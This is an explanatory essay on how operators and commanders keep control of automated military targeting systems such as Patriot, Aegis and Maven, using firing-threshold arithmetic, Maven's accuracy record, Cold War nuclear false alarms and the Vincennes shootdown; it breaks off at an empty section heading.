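# Human control of complex military systems under battlefield uncertainty

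## Operators, commanders and the systems they control

Modern armed forces automate much of the work of an attack. Radars and cameras find objects, software classifies them and ranks them by threat, and guidance systems steer the missile. Human control means that operators and commanders can still decide whether to use force, when, and against whom. Diplomats and lawyers argue over a standard called meaningful human control. Engineers, psychologists and officers face the more practical question of what a person adds to a decision that a machine could reach alone.

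A machine can detect, classify and aim faster than any person. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used software to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East. Cooper wrote that AI tools can turn hours or days of work into seconds, and in the same post he promised that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That promise needs to be justified, because in some fights human approval mostly adds delay. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the Ukrainian interceptor drone Octopus destroys incoming Russian drones without waiting for an operator to approve each interception. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than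 letting the machine fire under rules that people wrote beforehand.

Three systems come up repeatedly in this debate. Patriot is a US ground-based air defence system whose radar and computers track aircraft and missiles and can launch interceptors automatically or on an operator's command. Aegis does a similar job for warships. It links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, and it also has automatic modes. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, but does not fire weapons itself. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that US officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

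### The people and the machines

An operator, such as the Patriot crew member at the radar screen, runs a system while it is in use. A commander, such as the captain who authorises a launch from an Aegis ship, has the authority to order or approve the use of force and is responsible for it. The two often have different information. The operator may see the radar track or the video, while the commander has a summary and what the operator reports.

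A decision support system is software that gathers information and recommends targets or actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such software back to the 1970s and explain its role using the observe-orient-decide-act loop, Colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. The software helps with observing and orienting, then ranks the options for whoever decides. Maven, a prominent military example, has roughly 80,000 users, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which describes an interface where people check the labels that other Maven software has attached to images and other data. Maven may not remain a support system. In *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that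 it would be "a big deal" if the military started to direct attacks from the platform, as it could, because Maven now produces targets and hands them to humans for review.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. The directive governs such weapons in the US military, and in June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update it. Autonomous weapons are not new. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, arguably fits the definition.

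People, machines, software and procedures form a complex system when they are so closely connected that nobody can work out how the whole will behave by studying the parts separately. A Patriot battery belongs to such a system, along with the other radars that send it data, the transponders on friendly aircraft and the headquarters that clears it to fire.

### One engagement, from sensor to strike and review

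Soldiers followed a similar targeting sequence long before they had AI. According to a study quoted in the Army Times article *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, soldiers without the AI system Maven manually collect and process data, seek permission, match a munition to the target and grant permission. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature by Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, follows a fictional attack through the automated version. The six stages are data collection, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and assessment. People can influence such an attack at six points: when they design the system, plan its use, activate it, supervise it, abort the attack and review what happened.

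An army at war with a neighbouring country is watching a town there. Its software scores each resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force, and treats everyone who scores seven or above as a member. Someone chose that threshold when the software was designed, and the analyst on shift has to work with it.

Planning comes next. Over a month, algorithms that compare satellite images have flagged twelve sites of unusual activity. At one of them, a disused community centre, unmarked trucks come and go, so the army draws an electronic boundary around it and tracks every phone that crosses. A planner could also restrict what the system may do later. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* lists the usual means: limits on area, time and permitted behaviour, and conditions under which the system must stop.

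While tracking is active, a phone enters the area and sends a text message, which the software intercepts and translates. The analyst does not speak the regional dialect and wants a second opinion, but the duty translator is unavailable. The words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency protocol. Telecoms records match the phone to Christo, a 30-year-old man who scores exactly seven.

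The analyst is now supervising and has three minutes to confirm or reject the score. The evidence includes social media posts that may endorse the enemy force, six calls to its members in two weeks, and three camera sightings near one of its bases. About 20% of Christo's Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the force. All of this would fit either a fighter or a man whose cousins had joined up. The analyst skims the translated captions, skips some of the evidence and confirms the score. The software writes a report, which the unit's commanders quickly approve before sending a surveillance drone. At the community centre, the drone's software labels four people loading trucks as military-aged males, based on their size and gait. The analyst recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

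Until launch, the analyst can withdraw the recommendation and the commander can refuse it. After launch, the chance to abort depends on the weapon. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commanders and operators intended, the Department of Defense directive requires it to end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A weapon that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it can only end the engagement.

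Review starts with the damage, but Boardman and McNeish want the debrief to examine both how the technology performed and how people used it, and to give staff a way to report a loss of control. Such follow-up is not guaranteed. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

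Airwars wrote the story as a warning, and every accident in it makes a strike more likely. It is useful for seeing where errors can enter, but not how often they do. It also shows how little control a human approval may provide. Boardman and McNeish set out six dimensions of control from earlier NATO work: freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Christo's analyst is free to say no, but has far too little time and understanding of the situation.

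### In, on and out of the loop

An operator's role is usually summarized by the operator's position relative to a loop of decisions. The definitions below follow The Cipher Brief, and Just Security matches the first two rows to the Pentagon's terms.

| Position | What the person does | Nearest Pentagon category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each engagement | Semi-autonomous weapon | Altius, a US drone whose operator makes the final call on each target |
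| On the loop | Watches, and can stop an engagement | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Octopus, the Ukrainian interceptor |
| Out of the loop | Neither approves nor can stop it | Autonomous weapon without an override | V2U, a Russian attack drone, on Ukrainian intelligence's account |

Engineers also call on-the-loop work supervisory control. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on who selects the target, not on whether anyone is watching, so the operator can be on the loop or out of it.

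A weapon's category depends on how a force uses it as well as on its engineering. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still decide whether to attack or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. The category can also become less clear during a mission. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered. If the drones hunt down single tanks that supposedly belonged to it, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a person selected.

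The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it openly provides for weapons that fire without further human input. Many people believe that it requires a human in the loop, and a Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that it does (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz (2025) calls this supposed requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Targeting doctrine is moving in the same direction as the directive. An April 2026 revision describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

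### Taking part during use, and taking part before it

Positions in the loop describe only the part that operators and commanders play in decisions while a system is running, such as when a missile crew member rejects a target. Users can also be involved earlier, in design and testing. A crew member might try a prototype display and tell the engineers that two symbols look alike, perhaps years before the system is fired.

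A person can have control over a system's operation without control over its design, or the reverse. Christo's analyst took part in the decision but apparently had no say in the threshold of seven or the three-minute limit, which affected the outcome more than anything the analyst did that night. Boardman and McNeish report a related argument from the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who holds that control over design is the stricter kind. An operator on the loop may have a working stop button and still not understand why the system behaves as it does, so the button alone guarantees little. Control over design can also be incomplete. The NATO research group behind Boardman and McNeish's paper drafted model requirements for military AI, one of which is that the system give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and act. The square brackets, which are in the original,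 mark a number that each project has to fill in, and a sensible number is hard to find without testing the system with real users.

### Three reasons to involve people

The case for involving operators and commanders rests on three reasons. Each depends on claims that could be false, and the following sections test those claims against accidents, experiments and calculations.

A killing can't be reversed, and someone must answer for it. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the presidential memorandum of June 2026 likewise holds commanders at every level personally accountable. Autonomous weapons make this harder to apply. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a Russian drone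 that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. If they are right, no operator could have called it off, and only the people who built and sent it can answer for the deaths. This reason for human control is partly moral, and experiments can't settle the moral part. But whether an approver had the time and information to be answerable is a factual question, and according to the Airwars story, Christo's analyst did not.

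Battlefield information is also unreliable, partly because the enemy works to make it so. The Department of Defense directive lists jamming, decoys and spoofing (sending false signals) among the causes of weapon failure. One argument for human control is that a person can notice when the information makes no sense and hold fire until someone checks it. But operators mostly see the battlefield through the same sensors and software as the machine, and their doubts help only if they have a second source to consult or permission to wait. Christo's analyst rightly suspected the translation, but it made no difference because nobody was there to check it.

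Finally, large systems fail in ways that their designers did not foresee. Boardman and McNeish expect interactions between several AI systems and human teams to produce behaviour that nobody anticipated, and they warn that people may control each system separately and still lose control of the combination. The Department of Defense directive requires that autonomous weapons needing senior approval be quick to reprogram, so that engineers can correct behaviour discovered only in the field. Until they do, an operator may be the only part of the system able to respond to a situation that no rule covers. But operators can fail too, and the directive's list of causes of failure begins with human error and faulty human-machine interaction, followed by malfunctions, software errors and enemy action.

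## Deciding whether to fire on incomplete evidence

Christo's analyst had a score of seven out of ten and had to turn it into a yes or a no. Air defence crews face the same choice with a radar track, and drone pilots with a few seconds of blurred video. They can rarely be certain what they are looking at. Whether they should fire depends on how likely the target is to be hostile, and on how bad it would be to hit a harmless target or let a hostile one go.

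### The firing threshold

Suppose a crew must either fire on a contact, meaning any object that its sensors have picked up, or leave it alone. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile. Let Cw be the cost of firing on a contact that is not hostile, as the cruiser USS Vincennes did when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and let Cm be the cost of sparing one that is. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × Cm. Firing therefore has the lower expected cost when

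(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm

which rearranges to

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

How sure a crew should be before it fires depends only on how bad it is to fire on a non-hostile contact relative to sparing a hostile one. If firing on a non-hostile contact is nine times as bad, the crew should be more than 90% sure that the contact is hostile. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should be more than 50% sure. If sparing a hostile contact is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. A crew defending a city against attack drones may well have a threshold close to 10%, because a mistaken shot usually wastes an interceptor, while a missed drone may hit a block of flats. This is much of the case for letting interceptors such as Octopus fire without an operator's approval.

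The rule is a simplification. It measures dead passengers and a damaged warship on a single scale, but the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians regardless of how the two compare. It also allows only two choices, whereas a real crew can often wait. Waiting helps a lot when another minute will bring better evidence, but very little when the contact is a missile thirty seconds away.

### Why the base rate matters

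The value of p depends on both the accuracy of the classifier (software that sorts contacts into categories) and the base rate, which is the share of contacts that are hostile. High accuracy alone is therefore not enough to justify firing. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It is used in two places with 1,000 contacts each: a busy air corridor where 10 are hostile, and a battle zone where 300 are.

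| | Air corridor | Battle zone |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile contacts | 10 | 300 |
| Other contacts | 990 | 700 |
| Correct flags (95% of hostile contacts) | 9.5 | 285 |
| False flags (2% of other contacts) | 19.8 | 14 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 95% |
| Enough to fire at a 90% threshold? | No | Yes |

The corridor has so many harmless contacts that false flags outnumber correct ones by two to one, even at an error rate of 2%. A crew with a 90% threshold should therefore not fire on a flagged contact there but should fire on one in the battle zone, even though the software and the symbol on the screen may be identical.

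The calculation is quicker with odds. A hostile contact is 47.5 times as likely as a harmless one to set off a flag (95 divided by 2), so a flag multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by 47.5. In the corridor, a flag raises those odds from 1:99 to roughly 1:2, but the threshold for firing is 9:1. About 160 of the 1,000 contacts would have to be hostile for a single flag to justify firing.

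Ignoring this can be worse than having no weapon. If each spared hostile contact counts as 1 unit of harm and each wrongful shot as 9, a crew in the corridor that fired on every flag would cause about 179 units, while a crew that never fired would cause 10. In the battle zone, firing on every flag would cause 141 units and never firing would cause 300.

If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the contact in the corridor, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the probability that the contact is hostile rises to about 96%. But two algorithms that examine the same blurred image tend to make the same mistakes, and an operator who looks at that image after them may make those mistakes too. The operator can get information that isn't in the image by telephoning an air traffic controller.

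US planners seem to reason similarly about sea and land. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson relays an argument she heard while researching her book about Maven. Once a war has started and civilian ships have had time to leave a section of the sea, nearly everything left there is hostile, so US forces would be prepared to use algorithms that cannot tell exactly which ship they have found. She also told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that a missed shot at sea hits water, while a missed shot in a city hits civilians. The sea therefore raises p and lowers Cw. This reasoning depends on the civilians having left, since a fishing crew that never heard a warning to leave would look like a target.

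### Where the numbers come from

The decision in this example depends on five numbers. Engineers can measure two of them, the 95% and the 2%, by testing the sensor and its classifier. Estimating the base rate requires knowing whether a war has begun, which airlines fly the route and what the enemy has within range. A better sensor would not settle the last two numbers, the harm from each kind of error, because they require a judgment about lives, ships and political consequences.

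A screen that reads "92% hostile" seems to show the probability that a contact is hostile, but that score usually depends on the mix of examples in the software's training data. If half of those examples were hostile, the same evidence supports a probability of only about 10% in a corridor where one contact in a hundred is hostile. A missing signal can also mislead. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queries an aircraft electronically, and a correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder may not reply correctly either.

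### How war spoils the numbers

Camouflage lowers the share of hostile contacts that a classifier catches. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. He thinks the technology suits large offensives against unconcealed targets. Suppose camouflage cut the catch rate in the battle zone from 95% to 30%, while the false-flag rate stayed at 2%. The crew would miss 210 of the 300 hostile contacts, and 87% of the flags would be correct, just short of the threshold.

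Decoys instead raise the number of false flags. If the false-flag rate in the battle zone rose from 2% to 5% and the catch rate stayed at 95%, flags would be right 89% of the time, which is again too low. But firing at an inflatable tank wastes a missile without killing anyone, so a commander might reasonably accept a lower threshold where decoys are the main worry.

Weather can degrade the evidence as much as the enemy can. Snow and dense foliage hinder Maven, and its accuracy can drop below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, according to Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*. On drone boats, ocean spray on the lens has sometimes made the software lose the ship it was tracking. Jamming can cut off the data altogether.

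A crew can correctly identify a target but have a false or outdated position for it. Manson told Hendrix that a targeting device ran out of battery in Afghanistan in 2001 and, when it came back on, had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own. The strike hit the Americans who had called for it. US forces also reportedly struck a school in Minab, Iran, using coordinates from outdated intelligence.

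A classifier's error rates also hold only for conditions like those in which engineers trained and tested it. Maven's algorithms worked well enough in the desert, but when the US tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30% or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks in snow or distinguish an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Early in the war, when time was short, the US had to collect new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and have its vendors retrain the software before the scores began to recover.

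Software can also keep reporting high confidence when its accuracy falls sharply. Air Force Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the figures, blamed the training data. If the true probability that a contact was hostile was 25%, and wrongly firing is nine times as harmful as wrongly holding fire, firing had 27 times the expected harm of holding fire. An operator who can see snow on the ground has good reason to distrust software trained in a desert, but only if someone has told the operator where it was trained.

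Retraining is slow partly because it needs so many labelled images. A single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled ones, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, adds that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need, and that approval procedures freeze a model while conditions change. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven. She points out that an analyst often only has to identify a vehicle as a tank, but targeting may require telling a Russian T-72 from a T-90, and the enemy keeps modifying both. The US Army is trying to address the problem in advance by training its own target recognition software on images from a range of environments, so that it can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions. ExecutiveGov's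 *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that a live flight test is planned in Arizona.

### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy are old and may not reflect what the software can do now. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, its accuracy was roughly 60% overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gives narrower figures of about 60% for recognising a tank in good weather and 30% in snow.

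A single accuracy figure is also hard to use, because the firing rule uses the catch rate and the false-flag rate separately. A week into its first combat trials, Maven's software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true, because software that correctly labels 80% of the real objects in a video can still produce more false detections than correct ones.

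Newer figures are patchy, but *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after the US began using Maven in Ukraine, the software was still making ten false detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. Even if the software found all 50 of 50 real vehicles there, fewer than one detection in twenty would be right. The list could still help analysts, since checking 1,050 spots is much less work than searching the whole area, but nobody should fire on a detection that hasn't been checked.

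Reports of Maven's accuracy with ships are also mixed. The US began a big effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and Maven's algorithms can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told The Wire China that their accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be". However, NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* reports that Maven's accuracy has improved "to meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects.

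Human performance is hard to know, though. According to Manson, Maven's team had no human baseline, so it struggled to say whether its algorithms were better or worse than people. That is a reason to be careful with the 84%. People certainly miss things. Just before one planned US drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, the software detected him in less than a second. Modern War Institute (2026) says that algorithms can search more material than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. Pierson, by contrast, considers computer vision mature for spotting changes and following objects over time, and complains that analysts treat it as merely advisory even where it beats them. In those tasks, a false detection mostly just means that an analyst takes a quick look at something irrelevant.

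Some of Maven's builders expected it to prevent mistaken strikes as well as save labour. One team member told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken a shot that he saw kill friendly troops in 2011. But in *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian harm rose after the US introduced it. The rise does not prove that the software misidentified people because, as Kraus notes, more efficient targeting may also lead commanders to order more strikes.

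### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) distinguishes prediction from judgment to help identify which parts of a decision machines can take over. It defines prediction as using available data to fill in missing information, such as what a blurred shape is. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In the firing rule, p is a prediction, and Cw and Cm are judgments.

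Goldfarb and Lindsay's "Prediction and Judgment" uses an economic argument to conclude that armies that rely more on AI will depend more on people. When a good becomes cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Machine learning has similarly made prediction easier, so good data and clear judgment are now more valuable, and both tend to be scarce in war.

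*Artificial intelligence in war*, an earlier essay by Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), makes an exception for cases where people can state in advance exactly when to act. A machine can then apply that one judgment to many cases, which works well in logistics, where data are plentiful. They see a risk where the goal is clear but the data are poor, and give targeting error as an example. A weapon that has precise orders to destroy tanks but cannot reliably recognize them may fire on civilians or its own side.

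Better AI will probably supply much of the context too. The base rate is itself a prediction, so Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction doesn't reserve it for people. Manson says in Bateman and Manson that Maven already takes in about 179 data feeds. A system that compared a radar track with flight plans, ship movements and the previous night's intelligence could estimate the share of hostile contacts faster than a duty officer, and perhaps more accurately.

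The objection is weaker when applied to the harms of a wrong decision. Software can forecast how many sailors will die if a missile gets through, or how a neutral government will react to the loss of an airliner. Someone still has to decide how much risk to impose on the passengers to protect the sailors. AI could infer the relative weight commanders gave these harms in past decisions, but adopting that weighting is also a decision for which someone must be accountable.

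However, this does less for operators than it may seem to, because the person who makes the judgment could be a commander who sets the ratio a week before the battle. The operator on shift then has nothing to judge unless something happens that the commander did not foresee.

### Friction and an enemy who reacts

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, used the word friction for the countless small mishaps that make simple tasks difficult in war, which he thought always happen. Maven has had many of them. Military volunteers labelled its early training images inconsistently, and some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on them. When the team wanted to train an algorithm to hunt submarines, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

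Better AI can remove some friction, for example by labelling images automatically, but it also adds new kinds. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe personnel who already struggle to connect systems, negotiate access to data and work around configuration faults, and they expect AI to make military data systems even more complicated.

Clausewitz also stressed that in war the enemy fights back. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) quotes his remark that "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts". Unlike snow, an enemy studies a classifier to find out what it misses. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem.

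More capable AI may adapt faster when an enemy changes its camouflage or tactics, but the first few strikes after the change will still rely on error rates that no longer hold. During the early fighting in Ukraine, the US had vendors retrain algorithms overnight, and future systems may adapt within hours. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) makes a related argument about strategy, that AI will improve short-term political forecasts but that missing data, corrupted data and spoofing by hostile AI systems will still cause surprises.

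None of this shows that people do better than the software. A decoy that fools the software may also fool an operator who has only the same video.

### Orientation in Boyd's loop

Johnson's own argument is about orientation, the second step in John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop. For Boyd, orientation is how people make sense of what they observe, using their experience, culture and new information. It affects what they look for, as well as what they decide and do. Johnson argues that machine-learning systems cannot orient themselves in this sense. They learn from fixed data, cut off from the political and human setting, and are likely to go wrong in situations unlike those they were trained on. People can infer the most likely explanation for an odd clue and change their minds about what sort of situation they are in.

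Goldfarb and Lindsay assign machine prediction to this same step. This need not contradict him, because orientation includes both answering a question, such as whether a shape is a tank, and noticing that the question has become the wrong one. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies an enemy tank, but the crew has climbed out with their hands up. The software has made no error, yet the laws of war forbid attacking people who are surrendering. Or suppose a storm diverts an airliner into the battle zone. Given the base rate there, a flag is 95% likely to be right, but this aircraft should be judged by the base rate for traffic in the corridor. Even without an instruction covering either case, an operator might realise that the question had become the wrong one.

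The objection about better AI has strengthened most here. Johnson wrote about narrow algorithms in 2022, but Maven now includes Anthropic's Claude, a large language model that ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Such a model can read a weather report and a diversion notice together, and image software could learn to recognise raised hands. The general claim that machines cannot interpret a new situation is therefore no longer safe. However, a system can still use only the context that reaches it, and engineers cannot test it beforehand on situations that nobody has imagined.

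The same is true of a missile crew. Johnson concedes that human rules of thumb often produce biases and blind spots, and he cites research in which people deferred to machines more readily as the work became more stressful and hurried. He claims only that experience, emotion and even luck give people "a sporting chance" of sound judgment in the chaos of war. His theoretical case gives a reason to expect that operators will catch some errors that software misses, but he doesn't estimate how many they will catch or how many they will add.

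## What people catch and what they get wrong under pressure

The best-known examples of people catching a machine's error come from nuclear warning centres. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet computers gave false warnings of missile attacks, and the officers on duty worked out that no attack was happening.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a mass Soviet attack fed its data into the live displays at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The staff could not immediately tell that it was a test, so they began the procedures for a real raid. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the satellites and radars that should have detected them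 were working normally and showed nothing. Other command posts received data directly from those sensors. Officers noticed the mismatch within about a minute and declared the warning false in under six, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to become confident.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) links this alarm to a story in Robert Gates's memoirs. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then called back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

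On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip caused a false missile alarm. At 2:26 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives three reasons why officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were shown different attacks. NORAD constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was turning some of the zeros into twos. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

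Most of what these officers knew came from other machines. A program could have compared the sensors with the display, and NORAD later installed software to check that its outgoing messages matched the incoming data. Writing a program to detect when an attack made no military sense would have been much harder in 1980. A current language model could probably do it if it were connected to the other screens.

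Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites on the night of 26 September 1983, when the computer reported a US missile launch and then four more. He told BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". His crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but they could not see a launch in the satellite's pictures, and radar operators told him that they had registered no missiles. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Petrov also knew that a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense year, that the United States would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and that the satellite system was new and not yet reliable. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50. A commission reportedly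 found that the software had misprocessed the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig thinks the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by not passing the alarm on exaggerates the danger. The alarm apparently went up the chain automatically, as far as the General Staff, and officers at several levels would have assessed it. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. On a warning alone, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to send a launch order. Podvig's account fits better with what historians know of Soviet procedure, although he says that documents on Soviet accidents barely exist. Petrov was less sure that others would have caught the error. His colleagues were all career soldiers, and he believed that any of them would have raised the alarm.

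These cases are weaker evidence of good judgement than they look. Senators Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, US officers held 3,703 routine conferences about readings from the warning sensors or changes to them, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. That is about seven a day, and none concerned a real attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have had a perfect record, so the record doesn't show how the officers would have treated a real attack. The senators described an "air of confusion" on 3 June after everyone had agreed that the data were false, and they questioned whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off that night after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

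### What the crew of the Vincennes reported

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down and killed all 290 people on board. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) is the official inquiry, which the Pentagon published with a long endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The ship's Aegis system had collected accurate data, but the crew's reports did not match it.

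| | What the data showed | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending |
| Transponder | Mode III, which airliners use | Mode II, with a code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Speed | 400 to 475 mph | The speed of a fighter |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide civilian air corridor | Unusually far from the centre line for an airliner |

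The transponder error probably began when the operator pointed the IFF query at the area around Bandar Abbas. The query stayed there as the airliner flew away, because it had to be moved by hand. Atmospheric conditions let radio signals travel unusually far that day, so the equipment may have picked up a reply from another aircraft. The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

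Captain Will Rogers received correct altitude figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, one of the people reading out data on the contact, began wrongly calling out that it was descending. Three others supported him, though perhaps only because they had heard him say it. Fogarty's team found nothing in the recorded data to explain the reports. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first one, Rogers decided to fire.

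Crowe doubted that these mistakes changed the outcome. In his endorsement, he noted that an unidentified aircraft had left a military airfield during a gunfight, was closing at five or six miles a minute and had not answered repeated warnings. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, and Crowe thought he would have had to treat the contact as hostile even if nobody had called it an F-14. The Navy had also told its captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. It had clarified this rule after the frigate USS Stark held its fire against an Iraqi aircraft in 1987 and was hit by missiles that killed 37 sailors.

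But the crew of the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, so her crew had more attention to spare. Crowe was also not a neutral judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had first told the public that the airliner was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at over 500 mph.

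Aegis did not choose the target, and its makers never claimed that it could identify an aircraft's type. Crowe called that "a matter for human judgment". He suggested that the ship's large display should show whether a contact was ascending or descending. That would have let Rogers check the coordinator's reports while leaving the decision to him.

### Flight 752 and the losses of 2026

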